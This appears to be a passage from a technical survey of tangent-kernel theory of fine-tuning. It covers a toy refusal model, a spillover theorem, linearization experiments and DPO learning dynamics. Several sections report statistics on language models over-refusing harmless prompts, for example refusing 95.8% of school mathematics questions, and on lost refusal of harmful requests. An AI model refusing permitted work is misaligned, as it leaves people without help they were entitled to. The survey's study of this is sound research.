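Suppose a model has two features. One, with strength $\lambda_h$, is on when a request is harmful. The other, with strength $\lambda_s$, is on when the request uses a familiar phrasing, such as "tell me how to". The kernel between two prompts is the sum of the strengths of the features that are on in both. All the training prompts are harmful requests in the familiar phrasing, with a target score of 1, meaning "refuse". A score near 0 means "answer".

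Since every training prompt has the same two features, the kernel between any two of them is $\lambda_h+\lambda_s$. A harmful request in a new phrasing shares only the harm feature with them, so its kernel with each is $\lambda_h$. Kernel regression with no ridge picks the smallest weights that fit the training targets, and gives the new request the score

$$\frac{\lambda_h}{\lambda_h+\lambda_s}.$$

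By the same reasoning, a harmless request in the familiar phrasing gets $\lambda_s/(\lambda_h+\lambda_s)$. Harm and phrasing always vary together in the training data, so each contributes to the model's output in proportion to its strength.

| Test prompt | Score when $\lambda_h=1$, $\lambda_s=4$ | Score when $\lambda_h=4$, $\lambda_s=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar phrasing | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, new phrasing | 0.2 | 0.8 |
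| Harmless, familiar phrasing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmless, new phrasing | 0 | 0 |

If models refuse whenever the score is above 0.5, the model with strengths 1 and 4 answers harmful requests in new phrasings and refuses harmless requests in the familiar phrasing. The two scores always add up to 1, so in this example poor transfer always comes with over-refusal.

Every entry of the training kernel matrix is 5 in both cases, so the kernel averaged over the training prompts has the same single nonzero eigenvalue, 5, and the same eigenvector. The target lies entirely along that eigenvector, so task-model alignment is perfect in both cases. The generalized cross-validation estimate, which predicted the error of pretrained image networks well, would also be the same, because it uses only the training matrix and the training error. No calculation on the training kernel and training labels can distinguish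 the safe model from the unsafe one.

The two cases differ in the kernel between a training prompt and a test prompt, which is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. A developer could compute this kernel before fine-tuning, without knowing how the model will respond. But they would need an example of the new phrasing, so they couldn't check phrasings that no one has thought of.

Adding more training prompts of the same kind does not change the scores, but adding a few exceptions changes them substantially. For the unsafe model, with a ridge of 1 and a large number of ordinary training prompts, adding $m$ harmful requests in the new phrasing raises the score for such requests to $(4m+1)/(4m+5)$, which is 0.56 with one exception and 0.84 with five. Adding $m$ harmless requests in the familiar phrasing, with a target of 0, has exactly the same effect, because both kinds of exception are examples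 in which harm and the familiar phrasing do not occur together.

Safety datasets often contain many near-copies of the same request, which also makes it harder to estimate test error from the training data. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, showed that generalized cross-validation gives the wrong test error when training examples are correlated. They derived a corrected version for cases where the noise has the same correlations as the inputs. The correction removes the bias from repeated examples, but it can't account for a pattern that appears in none of the training examples.

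### Signs of the same problem in language models

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) effectively tested the over-refusal half of the toy example. They used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training prompts as harmless ones while keeping most of the wording. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had no safety restrictions. The model refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts before training, all of them after training on refusals alone, and 71.4% after training that also included general harmless requests.

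The model trained with general harmless requests refused less often as the wording moved away from the training prompts, with its refusal rate falling from 71.4% to 45.4% for the loosest of three paraphrases. The model trained on refusals alone still refused 96.4% for that paraphrase, which suggests that it was refusing nearly everything, so the first model's drop is more informative.

The toy example predicts that harmless prompts with matching wording should reduce this over-refusal more efficiently than general ones. Xue and colleagues found that the model refused 95.8% of school mathematics questions with about 22,000 general prompts, but only 1.0% with 248 matched ones. The toy example also predicts that matched prompts should improve refusal of unfamiliar harmful requests. Instead, the model complied with more of the harmful requests in Sorry-Bench, 8.0% with the matched prompts compared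 with 1.4% with the general ones. This comparison is hard to interpret because a model that refuses mathematics questions will refuse harmful requests too.

The strengths in the toy example depend on both the prompt and the output the model is trained to give, so they can't be determined from the prompts alone. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on the same harmful prompts with different responses. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in the XSTest benchmark when trained to give a stock refusal followed by an explanation, and 71% when trained to give only the explanation. Removing the stock refusal left its rate of complying with harmful requests at 2% on one benchmark and raised it from 2% to 6% on another.

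Kim and Kim attribute the difference to the model learning to associate the stock phrase with surface cues. Both conditions used the same pretrained model and prompts, so the model's activation covariance on those prompts was also the same and could not have predicted that one dataset would cause much more over-refusal than the other. The tangent kernel could differ, because it depends on which output the training changes.

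### The spillover theorem

The toy model has two features and a linear output. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for any smooth model. It gives conditions under which fine-tuning on a few examples must change the model's behaviour on other inputs.

*Spillover* is half the average squared change in the model's outputs on a set of evaluation prompts:

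$$\text{spillover}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{eval}}\,\big\|f_{\text{after}}(x)-f_{\text{before}}(x)\big\|^2 .$$

To predict it, Awasthi and colleagues compare two sets of gradients. Each fine-tuning example has a gradient, which is the direction in parameter space that changes the output on that example fastest. All combinations of these gradients form the *fine-tuning tangent space*. The evaluation prompts have gradients too, and they enter through the matrix

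$$K_{\text{eval}}=\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{eval}}\left[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^{\top}\right],$$

written here for a model with one output. A small parameter step $\Delta$ changes the evaluation outputs by an average square of $\Delta^{\top}K_{\text{eval}}\Delta$. The *tangent-space overlap* $\gamma$ comes from the direction in the fine-tuning tangent space that disturbs the evaluation prompts least:

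$$\gamma^2=\min_{v}\ \frac{v^{\top}K_{\text{eval}}\,v}{\|v\|^2}\qquad\text{over nonzero } v \text{ in the fine-tuning tangent space.}$$

This is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_{\text{eval}}$ restricted to that space. If it is large, every way of changing the fine-tuning outputs also changes the evaluation outputs.

For a linear model the argument takes three steps. Let $r$ list the gaps between the model's current outputs on the fine-tuning examples and their new targets, and let $\sigma$ be the largest singular value of the matrix of fine-tuning gradients. A step of length $\|\Delta\|$ can change the fine-tuning outputs by at most $\sigma\|\Delta\|$, so closing the gaps requires a step of at least $\|r\|/\sigma$. Gradient descent only ever moves along combinations of the fine-tuning gradients, so the whole step lies in the tangent space. Each unit of movement there disturbs the evaluation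 prompts by at least $\gamma$. Putting these together gives

$$\text{spillover}\ \ge\ \frac12\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2 .$$

In the toy example with strengths 1 and 4, if there is a single training prompt and the evaluation prompts are harmful requests in the new phrasing, then $\gamma^2=0.2$, $\|r\|=1$ and $\sigma^2=5$, so the bound is 0.02. The actual spillover, $\tfrac12\times0.2^2$, is also 0.02.

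In a nonlinear model, the gradients change direction as the parameters move, and the outputs change nonlinearly. Awasthi and colleagues show that when the gaps $r$ are small enough, both effects are small compared with the main one, and the bound holds with a smaller constant factor. The result requires the model to end up fitting the new targets while staying close to its starting point, as in the kernel regime. Most earlier results of this type assumed a very wide network, but this proof does not.

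They also worked out the linear case for Gaussian inputs. If the fine-tuning inputs have covariance $\Sigma_1$, the evaluation inputs have covariance $\Sigma_2$ and the fine-tuning examples are few enough, the spillover is at least a constant times

$$\|r\|^2\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_1)^2}.$$

The numerator depends on whether the two sets of inputs vary in the same directions. If two clouds of points each have variances of 9 and 1, and their long axes line up, $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)$ is 82. Rotating one cloud by 90 degrees lowers the trace to 18 without changing either spectrum.

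### Experiments on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, each a list of 80 numbers. They trained a model on a mixture of 5,000 examples from two populations, A and B. Then they changed the labels of a few inputs from A, fine-tuned the model on those, and measured how much its outputs changed on 1,000 inputs from B. They did this with a linear model, a two-layer network, and a model with one attention layer followed by a small network, averaging each condition over 40 trials.

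In one series of experiments, inputs from each of two populations lay close to their own six-dimensional subspace, and the number of directions the subspaces shared varied from zero to six. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six shared in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. The tangent-space overlap, computed from the gradients before fine-tuning, also rose as the subspaces shared more directions.

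This series can't separate the effect of gradients from that of similarity, because populations that share all their directions also look alike. In another series, the researchers therefore gave A and B the same average and increased the variance of B, which moved inputs from B further and further from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover grew, although it should have fallen if nearby inputs were the ones at risk.

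That result rules out the idea that distance protects a model's other behaviour, but it follows partly from the experiment's design. In a linear model, doubling the size of an input doubles any change in the output, so spreading B out automatically increases spillover. A stronger test would keep input size fixed and separate distance from gradient overlap, by including some nearby inputs with little overlap and some distant ones with a lot.

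The researchers also added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters. In the attention model with 100 fine-tuning examples, the penalty cut the total movement substantially, but spillover remained large wherever the overlap was large. The theorem explains this result, because a model that still fits the new labels has to move some minimum distance along directions that the evaluation prompts share. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on a narrow task, where similar amounts of parameter movement accompanied very different losses of broad ability. A developer who checks only how far the weights have moved could miss serious damage.

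### How far the theorem reaches

Like the learnability formula, the theorem assumes squared loss. Awasthi and colleagues expect the argument to extend to other training algorithms that keep the model close to its starting point, but they prove it only for gradient descent. Their experiments used a different optimizer, Adam, so the results' agreement with the theorem is encouraging but doesn't directly test what they proved.

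The bound is most useful when there are only a few fine-tuning examples. Each new example adds a direction to the tangent space, and $\gamma$ is a minimum over that space, so it can only stay the same or fall. Suppose the toy model also trains on a cooking question that shares no features with anything else. This adds a direction that has no effect on harmful requests, so $\gamma$ drops to zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, even though the spillover onto harmful requests is still 0.02. A safety dataset with thousands of varied prompts would very probably contain a direction like this.

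A low overlap therefore doesn't prove safety. The theorem sets a minimum on spillover, but a developer needs a maximum to know that later training will leave refusals intact. In the linear case, a maximum would follow from the largest eigenvalue of the restricted matrix and the distance the parameters move. The smallest eigenvalue is also hard to measure. Awasthi and colleagues found that it was often tiny and varied a lot between trials.

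The paper reports no experiments on language models. It presents overlap as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment that still needs detailed empirical study. Even if the theorem is true, overlap measured in real models may not predict the loss of safety.

Even a perfect estimate of spillover would not show the direction of the change, because the definition squares it. In the toy example, with strengths 4 and 1, refusal spreads to harmful requests in new phrasings, which the developer wants. With strengths 1 and 4, it spreads to harmless requests in the familiar phrasing, which the developer doesn't want. The spillover onto the affected requests is 0.32 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs to know the sign of the change on each kind of prompt and judge how the model should respond to those prompts.

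## When does fine-tuning behave like kernel regression?

The learnability formula requires a fixed kernel, and the spillover theorem requires a model that stays close to its starting parameters. Fine-tuning comes closest to these conditions when the pretrained model can almost do the task already and needs only a small change. A small language model learning to label film reviews often meets them, but often fails to on harder tasks. For refusal training, the evidence supports only a weaker condition.

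### Turning fine-tuning into regression

Write $\theta_0$ for the pretrained parameters and $\theta$ for the parameters after some fine-tuning. *Linearization* replaces the model with its first-order expansion around $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\langle\nabla f(x;\theta_0),\,\theta-\theta_0\rangle .$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ now acts as a fixed list of features for the input $x$, and training only chooses how much weight each feature gets. Gradient descent moves the parameters along combinations of the training gradients, so $\theta-\theta_0=\sum_j a_j\nabla f(x_j;\theta_0)$ for some numbers $a_j$. Substituting this into the expansion gives

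$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_j a_j\,K(x,x_j),$$

which is kernel regression with the tangent kernel, added to the pretrained model's own output.

The expansion leaves out terms that grow with the square of the distance the parameters move, so pretraining helps by reducing how far they need to move. Suppose a model with two weights outputs $abx$ and is trained to output 1.1 when $x=1$. If both weights start at 1, the output is already 1. The linear approximation raises each weight by 0.05, which gives a true output of 1.1025, close to the target. If both weights start at 0.1, the output is 0.01, and the linear approximation raises each weight by 5.45, which gives a true output of 30.8. Training the real model to the target increases its kernel, $a^2+b^2$, by 10% in the first case and 110-fold in the second.

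Malladi and colleagues proved a version of this for language models. They call a task *natural* if the derivative of the loss with respect to the output approaches zero as the pretrained model gets wider, meaning a wide enough model could do the task without fine-tuning. For such tasks, and under technical conditions on the network, fine-tuning a very wide model follows the linear approximation and leaves the gradients almost unchanged.

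Refusal may not be a natural task in this sense. The base Llama-2-7B model that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to most harmful instructions, so safety training had a lot to change.

### Fourteen language tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested the approximation on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and turned each into a fill-in-the-blank question. For a film review, they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

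Kernel regression reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's accuracy on 12 of the 14 tasks. The pretrained gradients therefore contain enough information to do those tasks, but fine-tuning could still work differently. To check, the researchers put the parameter change produced by fine-tuning into the linear expansion. The table gives accuracies, in percent, for five of the tasks with 64 examples per class and the Adam optimizer.

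| Task | Pretrained | Linear expansion | Kernel regression | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Film-review sentiment (MR) | 71.9 | 85.0 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 48.1 | 55.1 | 60.8 | 67.9 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 49.8 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 76.9 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 51.2 | 60.4 | 65.4 | 74.2 |

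The linear expansion accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the sentiment tasks and less than half of it on the other three.

Eight tasks consistently met both of the study's criteria for kernel behaviour. The linear expansion had to recover at least half of fine-tuning's improvement, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to be below 2. Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand. The second threshold is lenient, since entries could nearly triple on average and still pass. Almost every task passed it, including the MNLI and SNLI tasks on which the linear expansion failed, so passing it is weak evidence that the theory applies.

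The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. With the "It was" prompt and 64 examples per class, kernel regression scored 89.2% on SST-2 and fine-tuning with plain gradient descent scored 89.7%. With no prompt and a new classifier trained on top of the model, kernel regression scored 77.7% and fine-tuning 85.6%. The kernel also did poorly when the prompt kept the blank but not the words "It was".

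Malladi and colleagues explain the failures in the same way. Their prompt for classifying questions was only a colon, and their prompt for MNLI and SNLI put "Maybe" ungrammatically between two sentences. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit all of them. The pretrained model was well above chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel did badly, and near chance on RTE, another task about implication, where the kernel matched fine-tuning. So a developer could not reliably tell from the pretrained model's accuracy whether the approximation would hold.

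More data often made kernel regression a worse approximation of fine-tuning. On MNLI, fine-tuning's lead over kernel regression grew from 6.2 points with 16 examples per class to 11.0 points with 512. On paraphrase recognition, it grew from 0.5 to 8.5 points. But on question classification the lead fell from 24.3 to 9.0 points, and on SST-2 it stayed at about 1 point or less. Safety datasets usually contain thousands of examples, so results with 16 or 64 per class may overstate how well the approximation would work for safety training.

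Training settings also affect whether fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression. Kernel regression classified news articles about as well as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam did not follow the linear approximation. Malladi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the learning rate, which they had chosen for the best accuracy and which was large enough to take the model out of the kernel regime.

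Adam also needs a different kernel. Early in training, it behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry, so the matching kernel is $\langle\nabla f(x'),\operatorname{sign}\nabla f(x)\rangle$. This kernel is not symmetric, so the effect of $x$ on $x'$ can differ from that of $x'$ on $x$. Malladi and colleagues cite a result that no kernel describes Adam in general after long enough training with large batches.

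### Why LoRA can keep the same kernel

Many safety experiments use LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, $BA$. One factor starts at zero and the other at random values, so at the start of training the gradient for the zero factor is a random projection of the gradient for $W$. A random projection that keeps enough dimensions approximately preserves inner products between gradients, and therefore the tangent kernel. Malladi and colleagues used this to prove that, with high probability, LoRA of sufficiently large rank has almost the same kernel as full fine-tuning.

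In the paper's experiments, rank-8 LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning on several tasks. This would let a developer estimate the kernel from far fewer parameters. However, the theorem covers only plain gradient descent, and it explains LoRA's behaviour only when full fine-tuning is in the kernel regime.

### Forcing the model to stay close

A developer could also change the training so that the approximation holds. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ for moving away from the pretrained parameters. They switch it off for steps where it would work against the training objective. For squared loss and a constant penalty, they prove that after training time $t$,

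$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le 2L\,\|r\|\,\frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}.$$

Here $r$ lists the initial gaps between outputs and targets, and $L$ limits how fast the outputs can change as the parameters move. Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to $t$, but the penalty keeps the distance at or below $2L\|r\|/\beta$.

They then bound the difference between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of a linear model $\bar f$:

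$$\|f_t-\bar f_t\|\le b\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}\right),\qquad b=2L^2\|r\|\left(\frac{4L'\|r\|}{\beta}+1\right),$$

where $L'$ limits how fast the gradients change. This bound is much less useful than the first, because it keeps growing as training continues. The true difference cannot exceed $2\|r\|$, since neither model ends up further from the targets than it started, so after enough training the bound adds nothing. A stronger penalty doesn't shrink the bound to zero either, because the proof compares a penalized model with a linear model trained without a penalty. The bound also covers only the training inputs, while a forecast of transfer needs the approximation to hold on unfamiliar prompts.

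Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA to judge whether sentences are grammatical, using the CoLA dataset. A penalty of 10 cut the distance the parameters moved from 0.96 to 0.35, but the difference from the linear model fell only from 1.47 to 1.12. Accuracy barely changed, at 79.6% compared with 79.7%. On SST-2, penalties between 0.1 and 2 increased the difference from the linear model compared with no penalty, and only penalties of 5 or more reduced it. Staying close to the pretrained parameters therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a model is behaving linearly.

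The paper's title goes further than its theory supports. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of linearity applies only to fine-tuning with the explicit penalty. They think ordinary fine-tuning may sometimes have the same effect implicitly, but leave that question open.

### Does the condition number predict performance?

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also make a claim that bears directly on forecasting. They propose that a single number from the kernel's spectrum, computed before training, predicts how well fine-tuning will work. For a ridge $\delta$ and a training kernel matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues are $\mu_{\max}$ and $\mu_{\min}$, this *condition number* is

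$$\kappa_c=\frac{\mu_{\max}+\delta}{\mu_{\min}+\delta}.$$

Their argument starts from the fact that kernel regression leaves a fraction $\delta/(\delta+\mu_j)$ of the target unlearned along the $j$-th eigenvector. The training error, as a share of the error from predicting zero everywhere, must therefore lie between two limits:

$$\left(\frac{\delta}{\delta+\mu_{\max}}\right)^2\le\text{share of error left}\le\left(\frac{\delta}{\delta+\mu_{\min}}\right)^2 .$$

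These limits apply to error on training examples, so they cannot show how the model will do on new ones. The upper limit is $\kappa_c^2$ times the lower, so a large condition number means that the limits are far apart, but not necessarily that the error is high.

In practice the limits are very far apart. For one kernel in the paper, $\delta$ is 0.0001, $\mu_{\max}$ is 0.0030 and $\mu_{\min}$ is about 0.000002, so the training error could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96% of its initial value. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues observe that $\mu_{\min}$ is almost always close to zero, so differences in the condition number mostly reflect $\mu_{\max}$. Raising $\mu_{\max}$ lowers the smallest possible training error, but they claim that a higher condition number goes with worse performance. The correlation they report therefore doesn't follow from the theorem.

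The claim was tested with RoBERTa-base on CoLA and three sentiment datasets, SST-2, Yelp and IMDb. For each dataset, four different sets of layers and weight matrices were fine-tuned, and the kernel was computed from 32 training examples. Datasets with higher condition numbers generally had lower accuracy. For three of the four sets of weights, ranking the datasets by condition number gave exactly the right order for accuracy, and for the fourth, it gave exactly the right order for evaluation loss.

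Within each dataset there was almost nothing to predict:

| Dataset | Condition numbers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 to 11,618 | 73.15 to 73.44 |
| SST-2 | 451 to 6,792 | 82.68 to 83.60 |
| Yelp | 39 to 4,167 | 88.20 to 88.24 |
| IMDb | 10 to 5,899 | 89.49 to 89.56 |

On IMDb, the condition number varied by a factor of about 600 while accuracy varied by 0.07 percentage points. Nearly all of the correlation comes from differences between only four datasets. Guessing that grammar is harder for the model to judge than a review's sentiment would give much of the same ranking without computing a kernel.

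Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that comparing different kinds or numbers of trained weights is unfair, because the right value of $\delta$ depends on both and the experiments kept it fixed. They may be right, but then the test cannot show that the condition number helps a developer choose which weights to train. They also report smaller tests on two text-generating models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, and these tests have similar limits. For OPT-125M, the condition number was lower on IMDb than on Yelp (210 compared with 310), but accuracy was also 12 points lower on IMDb.

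The condition number was fairly stable, falling between 26 and 37 across five random samples of 32 examples. Computing it on Yelp took about 4 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for fine-tuning. Its main problem is that it ignores the labels, like the spectrum-only formula that did poorly in Wei and colleagues' tests on image networks. Randomly shuffling the sentiment labels would leave the condition number unchanged, but accuracy on new reviews would collapse.

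### How training on one response changes others

Classification gives each input a single label, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend the tangent-kernel equation to this case. For one token, a training step on prompt $x$ with desired token $y$ changes the log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$ by

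$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\,|\,x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y).$$

The correction $G$ is now a vector, the difference between the model's current probabilities and the desired token. The kernel $K$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and the matrix $A$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. For longer responses, the kernel depends on the responses as well as the prompts, so it can also describe how learning one answer affects another answer to the same question.

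Ren and Sutherland assume only that the *relative* influence of a training example on other examples stays roughly stable. This is weaker than assuming a fixed kernel, because the whole kernel could grow during training and still meet the condition. The assumption is enough to predict which responses will rise or fall together, but it doesn't guarantee the stable eigenvalues and eigenfunctions that the learnability formula needs.

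They trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of up to 1.8 billion on 5,000 examples from two preference datasets. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. During supervised fine-tuning, the probability of the correct response rose throughout. The probability of its paraphrases rose at first and then fell, while that of random strings of words fell throughout. This matches the account, in which training indirectly raises the probability of similar responses, but this effect fades as the model fits its targets, and all other responses lose probability because the total must be 1.

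When given one question, the model also assigned steadily higher probability to the correct answers to *other* training questions. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may cause hallucination, since a model could answer one question with material it learned for another. This is relevant to honesty, but they measured the probabilities of responses, not whether the model's statements were true.

Preference training with DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response. Ren and Sutherland show that this can raise the probability of the response that was already most likely, which they call the *squeezing effect*. Suppose a model begins its response to a harmful request with "Sure" 90% of the time, "I cannot" 9% of the time and a rejected opening 1% of the time. One step that pushes down only the rejected opening, with a step size of 1 on the raw scores, changes these probabilities to about 96%,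 4% and 0.2%. The refusal also becomes less than half as likely. In DPO, the simultaneous push towards the preferred response offsets some of this effect.

In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely, while the log-probability of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. They reasoned that the effect would be weaker if the rejected responses were more likely before DPO, so they first ran supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of response. When the models were compared after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. The theory suggested a change in training that then worked, which is better evidence than an explanation after the fact.

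Razin et al. (2025, *Unintentional Unalignment*) studied the same drop in the probability of preferred responses. They developed a score that identifies the training examples contributing most to this drop, and found that removing those examples reduced the resulting loss of alignment. A developer could use such a score to screen a preference dataset before training on it.

### Refusal, larger models and reinforcement learning

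*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked an approximate tangent kernel during refusal training. Lu, Xu and colleagues computed it for the first token of the response, between groups of 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 25 ordinary prompts. They divided each kernel value by that of a prompt with itself to get relative influence. Relative influence stayed fairly stable throughout training and was high between the harmful and the dangerous-sounding prompts. This supports Ren and Sutherland's weaker assumption for refusal, at least on average over small groups of prompts.

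They then tried to change the outcome by changing the kernel. Before refusal training, they trained the model's middle layers to represent harmful and dangerous-sounding prompts differently, which lowered the kernel between the two groups. On OR-Bench, a set of dangerous-sounding questions not used in training, Llama-3-8B then answered 85% instead of 59%. Its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 93% to 91%. Adding the same dangerous-sounding prompts to ordinary refusal training left the OR-Bench figure at 59%, so exposure to those prompts alone does not explain the gain. But the extra training stage changed the model's representations in many ways, so the lower kernel may not be the only reason for the improvement.

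This study did not test whether refusal training follows the linear approximation. The method of Malladi and colleagues could test this directly, by putting the parameter change from safety training into the linear expansion and comparing the refusals it predicts on unfamiliar prompts with those of the fine-tuned model.

Other work extends the kernel account to larger models and other kinds of training. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) presents a theory about training through a single token position and reports measurements on LLaMA-3-8B to support the claim that the kernel barely changes. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the one-step equation to preference training of models that process images and text. It attributes the squeezing effect to rejected responses that the model can already easily tell apart from good ones but that still produce large gradients.

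The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) uses the same equation for models that process images and text, but treats stable relative influence as a "reasonable hypothesis". It cites Ren and Sutherland's results, which came from experiments without reinforcement learning, and the small number of training steps compared with pretraining. None of these studies tests the linear approximation on honesty training.

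## What happens when fine-tuning changes the features?

When training changes a model's internal features, the tangent kernel changes too, and the initial kernel may no longer predict what the model learns. Networks that learn features often improve faster with more data than their initial kernels do. The same changes can hurt performance on unfamiliar inputs, because training may change the features of familiar inputs and leave other features unchanged.

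### The kernel regime depends on scale

Theorists often associate the kernel regime, also called lazy training, with very wide networks. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that it depends on the scale of the model's output, and that almost any model can enter it. They compared how much one training step lowers the loss with how much it changes the gradients. For squared loss, training stays close to the linear approximation when

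$$\frac{\|f_0-y\|\;\|\nabla^2 f_0\|}{\|\nabla f_0\|^2}\ll 1 .$$

Here $f_0$ is the vector of the model's initial outputs, $y$ is the vector of targets, and the derivatives are with respect to the parameters. The ratio is small if the outputs are already near their targets, or if they are so sensitive to the parameters that a tiny parameter change is enough to reach the targets.

The earlier model with two weights outputs $abx$ and trains towards 1.1. Its ratio is 0.05 when both weights start at 1 and 54.5 when both start at 0.1. In the second case, subtracting the model's starting output and multiplying the result by 1,000 lowers the ratio to 0.055, so the model trains lazily with the same two weights.

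When Chizat and colleagues used this rescaling to push image networks into the kernel regime, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.7% with ordinary training to 61.7% for a widened VGG-11, and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a widened ResNet. But the kernel-regime networks also did badly on their training images, with accuracies of 61.0% for the VGG-11 and 55.0% for the ResNet. Much of the gap therefore came from slow optimization, and keeping features fixed probably reduces accuracy by less than these figures suggest.

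In principle, a developer could estimate the ratio before fine-tuning to check whether a kernel forecast applies. A low value supports using the forecast, but a high one doesn't prove that the kernel will change, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The ratio also depends on the targets, so the same model could be in the kernel regime when fine-tuned on a task it can nearly do, but outside it when fine-tuned to refuse.

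### Why pretraining cannot be lazy

A network with one hidden layer of $n$ units outputs the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by an output weight. In the scaling that leads to the tangent-kernel limit, each output weight is about $1/\sqrt n$, and a training step moves each activation by about $1/\sqrt n$. The effects add up to $n\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=1$, so the output changes substantially while each activation barely moves. In another scaling, the output weights are about $1/n$ and each activation moves by about 1, so the output changes just as much but the features change too.

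In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) proved for a broad family of scalings that, as a fully connected network becomes infinitely wide, either its features change during training or training follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The result applies only to scalings in which the network remains stable and learns something.

In the kernel limit, pretraining leaves the final features essentially as they were at random initialization, so adding a new output layer and fine-tuning the whole network works no better than starting from random weights. Yang and Hu illustrated this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit but formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit.

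Pretraining helps real language models, so it must change their features. Fine-tuning could still be lazy, as in the theory of Malladi and colleagues, where a pretrained model needs only a small further change. A forecast must use the pretrained model's kernel, because formulas for the kernels of random networks leave out what the model learned in pretraining.

### The gap grows with more data

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how quickly networks and their kernels improve with more data. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m and compared it with regression using the network's tangent kernel at initialization. Both test errors fell roughly as a power of the number of examples.

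| Learner | Exponent | Error removed by doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Initial kernel of the actual network | 0.185 | 12% |
| Kernel of an infinitely wide version | 0.213 | 14% |
| The network itself | 0.307 | 19% |

At these rates, a hundred times more data would divide the network's error by about 4.1 but the initial kernel's error by only 2.3. The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed its width, learning rate and other training settings. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it toward that of the infinite-width kernel. A sufficiently wide network would therefore fit the theory better but learn less well than one of moderate width.

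Regression with the kernel extracted after training performed about as well as the network on the same images, so the change in the kernel could account for the network's advantage. But the kernel kept improving as the network trained on more images, up to about a million, even when the regression used only 500. No kernel from a smaller training run captured how the network would improve in a larger one.

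A forecast based on the initial kernel might therefore work for a short run and become too pessimistic for a longer one. In this experiment, the network and its initial kernel behaved alike for only the first 140 batches, about half a pass through the data. Malladi and colleagues' mixed results with larger datasets only partly fit this pattern.

Vyas and colleagues started from random weights and presented their results as examples of failure, without claiming that all tasks behave this way. A pretrained network needs to change less, which may be why Wei and colleagues found that tangent kernels came fairly close to fine-tuning on new image tasks.

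### How fine-tuning distorts features

A kernel forecast that underestimates performance on familiar inputs can overestimate it on unfamiliar ones. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting a pretrained model. *Linear probing* trains only a new output layer, or *head*, on fixed features, while full fine-tuning trains the features and the head together.

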